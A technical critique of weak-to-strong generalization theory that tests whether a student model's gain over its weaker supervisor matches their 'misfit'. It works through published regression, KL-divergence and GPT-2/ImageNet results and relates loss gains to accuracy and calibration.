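The student's representation is MolBERT, a BERT-type model with 12 layers and a width of 768 that other researchers had pretrained on molecules for 100 epochs. Charikar and colleagues pretrained the supervisors' representations themselves for only 2 epochs, using 2-layer models with widths of 8, 12, 16, 24, 32, 48, 64 and 96. With eight supervisors and three splits, each dataset gives 24 points.

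Charikar and colleagues conclude from the plots that misfit accurately characterizes the gain. They also published numbers for these experiments, which allow a closer check. For each supervisor, they list the student's actual error and the upper limit that Theorem 1 places on it, which is the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The table below gives both, rounded and ordered by the supervisor's width.

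| Width | Lipop: limit | Lipop: student | ESOL: limit | ESOL: student | FreeSolv: limit | FreeSolv: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.90 | 1.07 | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.09 | 4.78 |
| 64 | 1.06 | 1.14 | −0.25 | 1.52 | 2.91 | 3.84 |
| 48 | 0.97 | 1.13 | −0.36 | 1.46 | 3.00 | 4.52 |
| 32 | 1.06 | 1.13 | −0.30 | 1.66 | −0.16 | 5.00 |
| 24 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 0.49 | 1.63 | 6.50 | 6.59 |
| 16 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 1.88 | 4.86 | 7.36 |
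| 12 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 0.01 | 3.44 | 2.98 | 9.51 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.24 | 0.26 | 3.42 | 6.76 | 10.45 |

The student's error is above the limit in all 24 rows. Since

student's error − (supervisor's error − misfit) = misfit − gain

the gain falls short of the misfit in every row, by exactly the difference between the two columns. Both columns are average squared errors in the same units, and both are averages over the same three splits, so subtracting one from the other is legitimate. The shortfall runs from 0.04 to 0.17 on Lipop, from 1.14 to 3.43 on ESOL, and from 0.09 to 6.53 on FreeSolv.

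On FreeSolv with width 24, the shortfall is 0.09, but the limit's standard deviation across splits is 4.95, so the sign of that shortfall is uninformative. On ESOL, by contrast, every shortfall is larger than 1.1 and every standard deviation is below 0.8. The 24 rows are also not independent, because all the students use the same representation and the supervisors for a dataset share the same splits. Still, the shortfall has the same sign in every row, which is the opposite of what Theorem 1 guarantees.

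Much of this is hard to see in the plots because of their scale. The FreeSolv axes run to 200, so an average shortfall of 6.5 is barely visible. The Lipop axes run to 3, and the shortfall there is at most 0.17. Some supervisors evidently had errors many times larger than their students' errors. In such cases the misfit predicts the gain with a small relative error, even when the shortfall is as large as the student's own error.

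The axis labels on the ESOL plot are probably swapped. The horizontal axis is labelled as misfit but extends below zero, and an average of squares can't be negative. The printed labels would also make the gain appear to exceed the misfit, which contradicts the published numbers. If the labels are swapped, some of the gains on ESOL are negative, and those students did worse than their supervisors.

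Judging by the numbers alone, this is also possible. For the width-96 supervisor, the shortfall is 2.28, so the student improved on its supervisor only if the misfit was larger than that.

### The student's own error

The shortfalls are in different units for each dataset, so they cannot be compared directly. According to the overlap formula, half the shortfall is the part of the student's error that doesn't overlap with the supervisor's. Dividing this by the student's error gives the student's own share of its error, which can be compared across datasets. The share is 0% when gain equals misfit and 100% when the two models' mistakes are unrelated.

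| Dataset | Student's own share of its error |
|---|---|
| Lipop | 2% to 8% |
| ESOL | 35% to 82% |
| FreeSolv | 1% to 52% |

On Lipop, the supervisors also make almost all of the students' mistakes. These include errors caused by anything that neither representation captures, such as errors in the laboratory measurements. This is close to the theory's ideal case, although the students are not especially accurate. On ESOL, a third or more of each student's error is not shared with the supervisors.

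A finite sample can explain why the shortfall is consistently positive. Suppose the truth is realizable and the student's head differs from the exact projection because it was trained on a limited number of labels. On average, this difference adds the same amount to the student's error and to the misfit, and that amount is never negative because it is an average square. The gain falls by as much as the error rises, so the misfit exceeds the gain by twice that amount.

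If this were the only cause, sampling error would account for 1.14 of the best ESOL student's 1.39 error. The tables can't confirm that it is, because a student whose representation misses something the supervisor captures would also produce a shortfall.

On Lipop and ESOL, the student's own share is largest for the widest supervisor. These supervisors also produced the most accurate students, which have little inherited error left. Misfit therefore predicts the gain less well for the supervisors an experimenter would prefer to use.

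### Choosing a supervisor

Charikar and colleagues propose choosing among supervisors by training one student on each supervisor's labels and deploying the student with the smallest upper bound on its error.

On Lipop and ESOL, the rule picks the width-96 supervisor's student, which has the lowest error. On FreeSolv, it picks the width-32 supervisor's student, which ranks fourth with an error of 5.00, compared with 3.84 for the best student.

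A rank correlation measures how well the rule orders all eight students. It is 1 when the predicted and true orders are identical, and it averages 0 for random orders. The table shows the correlation for the rule, calculated from the unrounded values, and for a simpler method that uses only the supervisor's width and predicts that wider supervisors produce better students.

| Dataset | Error of the rule's pick | Lowest error | Rank correlation: rule | Rank correlation: width |
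|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| ESOL | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| FreeSolv | 5.00 | 3.84 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Eight supervisors are too few for strong conclusions. Two random orders of eight items have a rank correlation of at least 0.74 in absolute value about one time in twenty. The result for Lipop is clearly better than chance. Chance would produce a correlation as far from zero as ESOL's about one time in ten, and as FreeSolv's about one time in seven. Differences between neighbouring students are often smaller than their variation across the splits, so part of the true order is noise.

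The simpler method orders the students better on ESOL and FreeSolv, and worse on Lipop. Always choosing the widest supervisor gives the same pick as the rule on Lipop and ESOL and a slightly better one on FreeSolv, with an error of 4.78 instead of 5.00. Ranking the students by the supervisor's error alone would be a more important comparison, because it would show whether subtracting the misfit helps at all. Charikar and colleagues list only the difference between the error and the misfit, so we cannot make this comparison.

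The rule needs true labels to compute the supervisor's error. An experimenter who has such labels for some held-out items can use them to measure each student's error directly. This is more reliable than using a limit that the actual error exceeded in every row, and it needs no assumptions about heads or representations.

The rule is still useful in two cases. In the first, an experimenter knows the supervisors' errors from an earlier evaluation but has no access to its labels. The misfit is then the only new quantity to measure, and measuring it requires only unlabelled inputs similar to those in the earlier evaluation. In the second, an experimenter knows that several supervisors are about equally accurate, and the rule reduces to choosing the one whose student has the largest misfit. Charikar and colleagues suggest deliberately looking for supervisors that produce large misfits, and combining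 several supervisors to obtain a gain close to the sum of their misfits, but they did not test either idea.

Both uses depend on the student having the better representation. When the roles are reversed and the supervisors' errors are nearly zero, the limit is about minus the misfit. The student's error is then about equal to the misfit, so the rule selects the worst student.

Four of the eight limits on ESOL are negative, and they belong to four of the five most accurate students, so a negative limit doesn't show that the choice is bad.

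## Classification tests with trained heads

Most weak-to-strong experiments concern classification, and classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, not squared error. The squared-error proof does not carry over directly because its geometry needs a symmetric distance, and KL divergence is not symmetric. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (ICML 2025) found a replacement for that geometry, then compared gain with misfit on synthetic tasks, text and images, again with frozen representations. Gain matched misfit on the synthetic tasks but was smaller than misfit on text and images, although in their theorem misfit is the minimum gain.

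### The Bregman version of the inequality

Squared error and KL divergence both belong to a family called Bregman divergences. Each member comes from a curve ψ that bends upwards everywhere. Draw the tangent to the curve at a point *y*. The divergence D(*x*, *y*) is the height of the curve above this tangent at another point *x*:

D(*x*, *y*) = ψ(*x*) − ψ(*y*) − ψ′(*y*) × (*x* − *y*)

Here ψ′ is the slope of the curve. The divergence is zero when *x* equals *y* and positive otherwise. The curve ψ(*x*) = *x*² gives the squared error (*x* − *y*)². For probabilities, the negative entropy ψ(*p*) = *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) gives the KL divergence with *x* as the first argument.

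Now let *t*, *w* and *s* be the true probability of "yes" and the probabilities that the supervisor and the student give to it. Measure both models' errors in KL divergence with the truth first, so that the difference between them is the gain in cross-entropy. Measure misfit in reverse KL, with the student first. The squared-error identity then has a counterpart, which also holds for any three functions:

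gain = misfit + average of (*t* − *s*) × (logit *s* − logit *w*)

The logit, or log-odds, of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is also the slope of the entropy curve at *p*. As before, everything depends on the last average. Mulgund and Pabbaraju determine its sign with a known result, the generalized Pythagorean inequality. Suppose *s* is the member of a closed convex set for which D(*s*, *w*) is smallest. Then for every *t* in the set,

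D(*t*, *w*) ≥ D(*t*, *s*) + D(*s*, *w*)

If the student's class is convex and contains the truth, the gain is at least the misfit. The theorem of Charikar and colleagues is the special case of this result where ψ(*x*) = *x*².

### Why the student minimizes reverse KL

Forward and reverse KL change differently near their minima, so the inequality requires a student that minimizes reverse KL. Ordinary training minimizes forward KL.

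The derivative of reverse KL with respect to *s* is logit *s* − logit *w*. If *s* is the best fit in a convex class that contains the truth *t*, a small step from *s* towards *t* cannot reduce the misfit. The average of (*t* − *s*) × (logit *s* − logit *w*), which is the last term of the identity, is therefore zero or positive. The derivative of forward KL is (*s* − *w*)/(*s*(1 − *s*)), so its best fit guarantees only that the average of (*t* − *s*) × (*s* − *w*)/(*s*(1 − *s*)) is zero or positive, and the last term of the identity can have either sign.

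A student that cannot distinguish two equally common inputs must give both the same probability. Suppose the supervisor gives one input 0.5 and the other 0.99. A student that minimizes reverse KL averages the supervisor's log-odds, while one that minimizes forward KL averages the supervisor's probabilities. The table shows the gain for two possible values of the true probability, which is the same for both inputs.

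| Student minimizes | Student's answer | Misfit (reverse KL) | Gain if the truth is 0.95 | Gain if the truth is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.909 | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| Forward KL | 0.745 | 0.370 | 0.118 | 0.547 |

With reverse KL, the gain equals the misfit for either truth. With forward KL, it is a third of the misfit in one case and one and a half times the misfit in the other. Measuring the second student's misfit in forward KL, which gives 0.193, does not make it match the gain. Reverse KL makes the gain predictable here, but not larger. When the truth is 0.60, the forward student gains twice as much as the reverse student. Whether reverse KL also produces better language models is a separate question, and Yao, Yang and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* that it does.

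The first row of the table shows an equality, though the theorem guarantees only a minimum. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025), which applies the same geometry to a different problem, states that the Pythagorean inequality becomes an equality when the set is affine, meaning that it extends without limit like a line or a plane. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so no class of classifiers is affine unless it has a single member. Equality still holds when the best fit lies inside the class rather than on its boundary, as it does for the student that gives both inputs 0.909.

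Putting the truth first in the KL divergence lets an experimenter estimate the gain from a dataset of answers such as "yes", without knowing the underlying probabilities, such as 0.95. This works because cross-entropy against the answers equals, on average, cross-entropy against those probabilities. If the truth comes second, the KL divergence is infinite whenever the answer is "yes" and the student gives "no" any probability.

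With the truth second, though, ordinary training would satisfy the theorem. The log-odds of a single sigmoid head are a linear function of the representation, so the set of log-odds is convex even though the set of probabilities is not. The curve ψ(*x*) = ln(1 + e^*x*) generates a Bregman divergence between log-odds, and this divergence equals the KL divergence between the two probabilities in the opposite order. Applied to it, Mulgund and Pabbaraju's general theorem gives, for a head that minimizes forward KL,

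D(*w*, *t*) − D(*s*, *t*) ≥ D(*w*, *s*)

provided that the true log-odds are linear in the representation. D is the KL divergence here. The direction that works thus depends on whether the probabilities or the log-odds form the convex set. On ordinary labelled data, however, nobody can measure the errors on the left-hand side.

### Averaging many heads

The theorem for reverse KL requires a convex set of probabilities, which a sigmoid or softmax head does not provide. Mulgund and Pabbaraju make the class convex by adding every weighted average of its members. For two classes and *N* possible inputs, *N* + 1 heads are enough to build any such average, but real tasks have far too many possible inputs, so they train a fixed number *k* of softmax heads on the same frozen representation. The student's output is a weighted average of the *k* heads' probabilities, with trained positive weights that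 sum to 1.

For *c* classes, they prove that

gain ≥ misfit − O(√(*c*/*k*))

The proof compares *k* heads with the full convex class by random sampling:

1. The best fit in the full class is a weighted average of heads, possibly a very large number of them.
2. Draw *k* of these heads at random, with the weights as probabilities, and average them equally. The expected misfit of this average exceeds the best misfit by at most the sum of ρ over the classes, divided by 8*k*. For each class, ρ is the largest value of 1/probability that any head in the class of functions can give, averaged over the inputs.
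3. At least one draw does as well as the expected value, so the best average of *k* heads does too.
4. Because the full class is convex, a student whose misfit is nearly minimal is close to the best fit. Converting this closeness into a limit on the student's error against the truth costs a square root, which turns 1/*k* into 1/√*k*.

Halving the error term takes four times as many heads. The term also grows faster than √*c* with the number of classes, because its √*c* factor is multiplied by ½ρ^(3/2), where ρ takes its largest value. Since the *c* probabilities add up to 1, the largest ρ is at least *c*, so the term is at least *c*²/(2√*k*).

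Even with two classes, the guarantee is very weak. If ρ is 10 and *k* is 100, the error term is about 2.2, while a model that always predicts 0.5 has a cross-entropy of only 0.69. Numerical calculations by Mulgund and Pabbaraju suggest that the exponent 3/2 could be lowered to 1 for two classes, which would reduce the term to about 0.7. They also note that their experimental results are much tighter than the theorem.

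The method also makes training harder. Ordinary cross-entropy with one linear head is convex in the weights, so gradient descent can find the best ones. Reverse KL with averaged heads is not convex, so training may stop at a worse fit, whereas the theorem assumes a nearly exact one. The theorem also requires ρ to be finite, which a penalty on large weights can ensure.

Xu and colleagues use one ordinary classifier and average over supervisors instead. A supervisor depends on the random sample it trained on, so many different supervisors could have led to the same student. In the identity, they replace the supervisor's log-odds with the average log-odds of all these supervisors. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the expected gain is then at least the expected misfit minus a product of two distances:

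- the typical distance between the student's probabilities and the truth;
- the typical distance between the student's log-odds and the supervisors' average log-odds.

This requires neither convexity nor realizability, and the gain matches the misfit if the student reproduces the supervisors' average. But an experimenter usually cannot compute that average, and measuring the distance to the truth requires true labels. Xu and colleagues prove that the product vanishes for large students in a squared-error example, but they only conjecture a similar result for cross-entropy.

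They also rewrite the reverse KL misfit as reverse cross-entropy minus the entropy of the student's output, and conclude that confident students are more likely to beat their supervisors. This holds if the other terms stay the same, but a student that becomes more confident in a wrong answer moves away from the truth, which can increase the product of distances.

### Synthetic tasks

Mulgund and Pabbaraju's synthetic test repeats the pretrained version of the regression test, with the same network sizes and numbers of tasks and inputs, but adds a final softmax so that each task assigns probabilities to *c* classes. The supervisor's head trains on the true probabilities with ordinary cross-entropy, and the student's 100 averaged heads train on the weak labels with reverse KL.

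The test covers 2, 10, 50 and 100 classes. Gain and misfit are nearly equal in all four cases, with more scatter at 100 classes. Mulgund and Pabbaraju connect the scatter to the error term, since √(*c*/*k*) rises from 0.14 at 2 classes to 1 at 100. The term only limits how far the gain can fall below the misfit, so it is consistent with the scatter but does not predict its size.

A bound this loose cannot explain why the points lie so close to the line. The calculus argument for smooth nonlinear heads in regression explains it better, and it carries over to reverse KL. If the truth is a softmax head with weights close to the student's, the last term of the identity is approximately zero. The argument applies to a single head as well as to 100. It requires the student to be near the truth, but it does not require a convex class.

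### GPT-2 and AlexNet as supervisors

For the real data, Mulgund and Pabbaraju use GPT-2, a 2019 family of language models in four sizes, along with the image networks from Burns and colleagues' experiment.

| Data | Task | Classes | Supervisor | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions about a passage | 2 | smallest GPT-2 | GPT-2 medium, large, XL |
| SciQ | science exam questions | 2 | smallest GPT-2 | GPT-2 medium, large, XL |
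| CosmosQA | reading questions that need common sense | 2 | smallest GPT-2 | GPT-2 medium, large, XL |
| Amazon Polarity | positive or negative product reviews | 2 | smallest GPT-2 | GPT-2 medium, large, XL |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 10 | AlexNet | ResNet-50, ViT-B/8 |
| ImageNet | photographs | 1,000 | AlexNet | ResNet-50, ViT-B/8 |

The tests left out a fifth text dataset of chat preferences because earlier results on it were extremely noisy and no model seemed to do better than guessing.

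Mulgund and Pabbaraju train only the heads of each model. On the text tasks, they train the student's 100 averaged heads on the weak labels, using reverse KL and a penalty on large weights. They train each supervisor once and each student ten times, with different random starting weights for the heads, and report averages.

On all four text datasets, every student has a lower test loss than its supervisor. As the student grows from GPT-2 medium to large to XL, the misfit rises and the student's loss falls. Since the supervisor stays the same, a lower student loss means a larger gain. The same pattern holds on the image datasets from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/8.

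The ten runs show that the pattern doesn't depend on the starting weights of the heads. They don't test a supervisor trained on a different sample or other pretrained networks. The four text datasets also share the same three students, so they don't provide four independent rankings. In these tests the larger GPT-2 student always has the larger misfit and the larger gain, so picking the largest student would lead to the same choice without measuring misfit.

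On ImageNet, Mulgund and Pabbaraju report higher accuracy for the ViT-B/8 student than the 64.2% that Burns and colleagues report. Mulgund and Pabbaraju used reverse KL and 100 heads, while Burns and colleagues used ordinary cross-entropy and one head, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of the number of heads. On the text tasks, Mulgund and Pabbaraju's accuracies are lower than those of Burns and colleagues, who fine-tuned whole networks. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's theorem is not about accuracy.

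### Misfit larger than gain

Misfit and gain rise together on the real data, but the misfit is consistently larger than the gain. Under the theorem, the gain should be at least as large as the misfit, apart from an error term. An experimenter who treated the misfit as a guaranteed minimum gain would therefore have overestimated these students' improvement.

One possible cause of the difference between misfit and gain is the number of heads, *k*. To test this, Mulgund and Pabbaraju trained the largest student for each dataset with 1, 10, 50 and 100 heads. On every dataset except ImageNet, the difference shrinks as *k* grows, but after a certain point adding heads has little effect. They suspect that ImageNet is an exception because its 1,000 classes (*c*) dominate the error term, which is plausible, since √(*c*/*k*) is still 3.2 with 100 heads.

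The shrinking difference between misfit and gain is weaker evidence for the theorem than it seems. A student with more heads can fit everything that a student with fewer heads can, so its minimum misfit is the same or lower. Part of the difference may therefore disappear because the misfit falls, even if the gain does not increase. The difference also levels off above zero, so the number of heads cannot be its only cause.

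The penalty on large weights is another possible cause, but it was not tested separately. It pulls the student's probabilities towards 0.5. Suppose the truth and the supervisor both give 0.9, and the penalty holds the student at 0.7. The misfit is 0.15, but the gain is −0.12, because the student has only lost confidence in a correct answer. Limited data could also contribute, as in the regression tests, because GPT-2 XL's representation has 1,600 entries, so 100 heads have 160,000 weights.

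Mulgund and Pabbaraju consider failed realizability a significant cause. Their evidence is that even students trained on true labels have a considerable test loss. This evidence is indirect, because part of that loss may be the entropy of the true labels, which no student can reduce.

### Replacing the truth with the best student

In a more direct test, they train the strong model on true labels and call the result the best possible strong model. They then measure the errors of the supervisor and the weakly trained student against this model's predictions instead of the true labels, which leaves the misfit unchanged. In a plot that pools the text and image datasets, the misfit then matches the gain much more closely.

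Because the expected gain depends linearly on *t*, algebra gives the exact effect of the change. Write *b* for the probability that the best student gives. Then

gain against the truth = gain against *b* + average of (*t* − *b*) × (logit *s* − logit *w*)

The factor *t* − *b* is the part of the truth that even the best student misses. If the best student is a single head trained on the true labels without a penalty, the average product of *t* − *b* with every linear function of the representation is zero. When the weakly trained student also has a single head, logit *s* is such a function, so it drops out and the last term becomes minus the average of (*t* − *b*) × logit *w*. This term is negative when the supervisor's log-odds contain correct information that the best student's head cannot express, as in the regression example in which the student dropped a useful feature.

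The repair supports the realizability explanation because poor optimization or too few training items would still push the weakly trained student away from its best fit, and the new plot would still show a shortfall. The penalty is an exception because, if Mulgund and Pabbaraju also applied it to the reference student, both students' probabilities are too close to 0.5 and the comparison hides the penalty's effect.

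However, the repair is little evidence of the improvement an experimenter cares about. If the weakly trained student is an exact best fit in a convex class, the inequality holds for every reference in that class, including a very inaccurate one. So agreement in the new plot confirms the geometry of the theorem for these students, but it cannot confirm that they moved closer to the truth.

The two comparisons can give very different gains. In the last row of the earlier regression table, where the student drops correct information about *v*, the gain measured against the truth is −0.64. Measured against the best student, which predicts 2*u*, the supervisor's error is 0.89 and the student's is 0.25, so the gain is 0.64, equal to the misfit.

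The new reference also favours the student, because it uses the same representation as the student and misses the same parts of the truth. Like the rule for choosing a supervisor, it requires true labels.

### KL tests on regression

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also study KL divergence, in both directions. For classification, they prove only that the gain lies between −*C*√misfit and +*C*√misfit, with the misfit in forward KL. The constant *C* is (√2/γ) ln(1/γ), where γ is the lowest probability that any of the models gives to a class. This result holds for any student, but it does not determine whether the gain is positive or negative, and the range is wide. With γ = 0.1 and a misfit of 0.01, the limits are about ±3.3, while the error for two classes with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 cannot exceed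 1.8.

Yao and colleagues' version of gain ≥ misfit is for regression. Each model gives every input a single number between 0 and 1, and they rescale these numbers to add up to 1 over all inputs. A model's output is then one distribution over the inputs, whereas a classifier produces a separate distribution over the classes for each input. They prove that a student trained with reverse KL gains at least its misfit if the model class is convex and contains the truth. A second theorem adds error terms to cover a finite sample and a model class that only approximates the truth.

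For forward KL, they measure errors with the truth second and need an additional condition. Summed over the inputs, the quantity

(*s* − *w*) × (*t*/*s* − 1 − ln(*t*/*s*))

must be zero or negative. The second factor is zero where the student is right and grows as its answer departs from the truth. The condition therefore holds if the student gives lower answers than the supervisor wherever it is badly wrong. Training does nothing to bring this about, checking it requires the truth, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail. They need it because linear heads make the outputs themselves a convex set, which suits reverse KL. A sigmoid head makes the log-odds convex, so forward KL needs no such condition there.

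In their synthetic tests, the true representation is a random 16-layer network. The supervisor has 2 layers, the student has 8, and both train linear heads on frozen representations. Like the regression tests of Charikar and colleagues, these tests have realizable, pretrained and perturbed versions, with 100 tasks each. With reverse KL, the points cluster around the line where gain equals misfit in all three versions, and with forward KL they generally do too.

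The first theorem covers the reverse KL result in the realizable version, and the theorem with error terms covers the other two versions. The forward KL result is not guaranteed, because the plots do not show whether the extra condition held. Forward and reverse KL probably gave similar results because both are approximately the same weighted squared error when two models give similar answers. For probabilities of 0.50 and 0.55, the KL divergence is 0.0050 in either order, whereas the order mattered in the earlier example of 0.9 and 0.6. The tests are therefore weak evidence that forward KL would behave as well when student and supervisor differ strongly.

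## Misfit in the loss and gain in accuracy

The theorems on misfit concern a loss, but people who use a classifier usually care about its accuracy, which depends only on which class gets the most probability. Mulgund and Pabbaraju expect accuracy to improve as misfit grows, because accuracy tends to rise as a reasonable loss falls, but they note that this relationship is "not theoretically guaranteed".

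### Loss gains that correct nothing

Suppose the true answer to a question is "yes", the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, and the student gives it 0.9. The reverse KL misfit is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23

and the loss gain is ln(0.9/0.6) ≈ 0.41. The gain exceeds the misfit, as in the theorem, but both models answer "yes", so the accuracy gain is zero.

Conversely, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models can give a class nearly equal probabilities, such as 0.49 and 0.51, and still make different predictions. The table compares these cases, with "yes" as the true answer in every row.

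| Supervisor's probability of "yes" | Student's probability of "yes" | Reverse KL misfit | Loss gain | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.41 | none |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 2.20 | none |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.0008 | 0.04 | one mistake corrected |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.0008 | −0.04 | one new mistake |

The largest misfit and the largest loss gain both come from an item that both models get wrong.

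Loss can improve while accuracy gets worse. Suppose a supervisor is right on seven of ten items, assigning probability 0.55 to the true answer each time, and wrong on three, assigning 0.95 to the wrong answer each time. Its student assigns 0.9 to the true answer on six of the items the supervisor got right, and 0.45 on the other four. Cross-entropy falls from 1.32 for the supervisor to 0.38 for the student, and this loss gain of 0.93 is more than twice the misfit of 0.38. Accuracy falls from 70% to 60%.

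The problem remains even when the student's probabilities are exactly right. The last term of the KL identity is then zero, because it contains the student's distance from the truth as a factor, so the loss gain equals the misfit. In each row below, the supervisor gives every item the same probability of "yes", and the student splits the items into two equal halves.

| Supervisor's probability | Student's two probabilities | Misfit and loss gain | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
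|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 and 0.30 | 0.205 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 0.98 and 0.52 | 0.167 | 75% | 75% |

The students have similar misfits, but one gains 20 points of accuracy and the other gains nothing. The student in the bottom row is much better than its supervisor at identifying which items are doubtful, but "yes" is still the better answer for all of them.

The loss does limit the error rate. When a two-class model gets an item wrong, it has given the true class a probability of at most 0.5, so its cross-entropy on that item is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Its error rate is therefore at most its average cross-entropy divided by 0.69. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of items and always gives its answer a probability of 0.7, so that its cross-entropy is 0.61. The student is guaranteed to make fewer errors than the supervisor only if its cross-entropy is below 0.3 × 0.69 ≈ 0.21,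 so the misfit would have to be very large, above 0.40. A student can gain accuracy with a much smaller misfit, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee it.

### The accuracy identity

Accuracy also has an exact relation, but it uses disagreement instead of misfit. An item is a correction if the student is right and the supervisor is wrong, and a new error if the reverse is true.

1. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, add equally to the two accuracies. The accuracy gain is therefore the share of corrections minus the share of new errors.
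2. With two classes, exactly one of two different predictions is right. The disagreement is therefore the share of corrections plus the share of new errors.
3. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

accuracy gain = disagreement − 2 × share of new errors

If *p* is the share of disagreements in which the student is right, this becomes

accuracy gain = disagreement × (2*p* − 1)

This is the squared-error identity applied to predictions of 0 and 1. The supervisor's and student's squared errors become error rates, the misfit becomes the disagreement, and the cross term becomes the share of new errors. In the projection proof, the cross term is zero or negative, so the gain is at least the misfit. Here the cross term is a share and cannot be negative, so the accuracy gain is at most the disagreement. The two are equal only if every disagreement is a correction.

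Suppose a supervisor is right on 700 of 1,000 items, and its student disagrees with it on 150. If the student is right on 110 of the 150, it makes 40 new errors and is right on 770 items, a gain of 7 points. If the student is right on only 60, the disagreement is still 15%, but the student makes 90 new errors and is right on 670 items, a loss of 3 points.

A student that disagrees at random does worse than either. The supervisor is wrong on 30% of items, so a random change of answer corrects a mistake only 30% of the time, and 150 such changes would lower accuracy by 6 points. A student that is right in 40% of its disagreements is better than random at finding its supervisor's mistakes, but it still loses accuracy. To gain accuracy, it needs a *p* above 50%, however accurate the supervisor is, and this gets harder as the supervisor makes fewer mistakes.

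The number of mistakes the supervisor makes also limits how much disagreement can raise accuracy. This supervisor makes 300 mistakes, so a student that disagrees on 450 items makes at least 150 new errors and gains at most 15 points. A student that disagrees on 300 items could gain 30 points.

With more than two classes, both models can be wrong in different ways. These items count as disagreements but do not affect accuracy, so the identity needs an extra term:

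accuracy gain = disagreement − 2 × share of new errors − share of items with two different wrong answers

With more than two classes, the gain is disagreement × (2*p* − 1) plus the share of items with two different wrong answers, where *p* is the share of disagreements in which the student is right. The student gains accuracy if it is right in more of the disagreements than the supervisor, even if *p* is below half. For example, if the models disagree on 150 of 1,000 items, and the student is right on 60 of these, the supervisor on 40 and neither on 50, the student gains 2 points although *p* is 40%. Items with two different wrong answers can be common on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and where AlexNet is wrong on 43% of images. A large disagreement there may therefore include few corrections and few new errors.

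Charikar and colleagues expect misfit to characterize the gain in classification "at least to some extent", and they note that the kind of disagreement might matter. The identity shows that the gain in accuracy depends only on the amount of disagreement, *p* and, with more than two classes, the items where both models are wrong. Measuring *p* requires true labels, as does measuring the sign of the loss gain in Li and Cai's analysis.

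### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that "yes" is correct for 80% of the items it gives a 0.8 probability of "yes". Calibration affects misfit and loss but need not affect accuracy.

Multiplying all of a model's log-odds by the same positive number makes it more or less confident but never moves a probability across 0.5. A factor of 5.4, for example, turns 0.6 into 0.9. The student in the opening example could therefore be a more confident copy of its supervisor. If the supervisor was underconfident, the student has a loss gain and a misfit, but it has corrected none of the supervisor's errors.

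An experimenter with some labelled items can check how much of the student's improvement in loss came from calibration by rescaling the supervisor with the factor that gives it the lowest loss on those items. If the student's advantage over the rescaled supervisor is much smaller than over the original, most of the improvement came from calibration.

Yao and colleagues prove that the student's calibration error differs from the supervisor's by at most

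2√(1 − e^(−misfit))

where the misfit is in forward KL and the calibration error runs from 0 to 2. A student that copies a badly calibrated supervisor therefore inherits its calibration. The limit loosens quickly, from 0.20 at a misfit of 0.01 to 0.62 at a misfit of 0.1, so a student with a substantial misfit may be much better or much worse calibrated than its supervisor.

They also measured calibration in models of the GPT-2 and Pythia families, which learned to pick the more harmless of two chatbot replies. Larger students tended to be worse calibrated. In the GPT-2 experiments of Mulgund and Pabbaraju, larger students had larger misfits. If both patterns occur together, part of a large student's extra misfit may come from its confidence rather than from answers that differ from the supervisor's.

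Misfit limits how often the student and supervisor can differ widely. The KL divergence between two probabilities is at least twice the square of their difference (Pinsker's inequality). If the average misfit is 0.01, the two models' probabilities can differ by 0.2 or more on at most one item in eight. The models can still predict different labels on many items where both probabilities are close to 0.5.

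### Hard and soft labels

Soft labels record the supervisor's confidence as well as the class it chose, which is all that hard labels record. This changes which of the supervisor's answers the student can contradict with little added loss.

Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.49, so it answers "no". This example adds 0.0008 to the forward KL misfit if the supervisor's soft label was 0.51, and 0.66 if it was 0.99. With hard labels, it adds 0.71 in both cases, because both labels round to 1.

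Training on soft labels therefore makes it easier for the student to overturn the supervisor's hesitant answers than its confident ones. This helps accuracy if the hesitant answers are more often wrong. A calibrated supervisor is wrong on 49% of the answers it gives with 0.51 confidence and on 1% of those it gives with 0.99 confidence. But overturning hesitant answers at random would slightly reduce accuracy, so the student needs its own knowledge of the task to improve on the supervisor.

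Hard labels also make misfit harder to interpret. A student that assigns a probability of 0.7 to the supervisor's class on every example has a misfit of 0.36, even though its disagreement with the supervisor is zero. Hard labels make reverse KL infinite, so experimenters cannot use it.

The confidence term of Burns and colleagues has a related effect. As Goel and colleagues describe it, the term adds a cross-entropy between the student's probability and its own prediction, thresholded to 0 or 1. This rewards the student for being more confident, even where it already agrees with its supervisor. Its misfit can therefore grow without any new disagreement, so misfits from training with and without the term are not directly comparable.

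### Thresholds chosen after training

With two classes, experimenters usually count a probability above 0.5 as "yes". They can move this threshold after training, which changes accuracy and disagreement but leaves the misfit and the loss gain unchanged.

Suppose a supervisor's probabilities of "yes" are all somewhat too low. It is right on 700 of 1,000 items with a threshold of 0.5 and on 760 with a threshold of 0.4. If its student is right on 770 with a threshold of 0.5, the accuracy gain is 7 points over the supervisor at 0.5 but only 1 point over the supervisor at 0.4. A fair comparison would choose each model's threshold using the same labelled items, separate from the test items.

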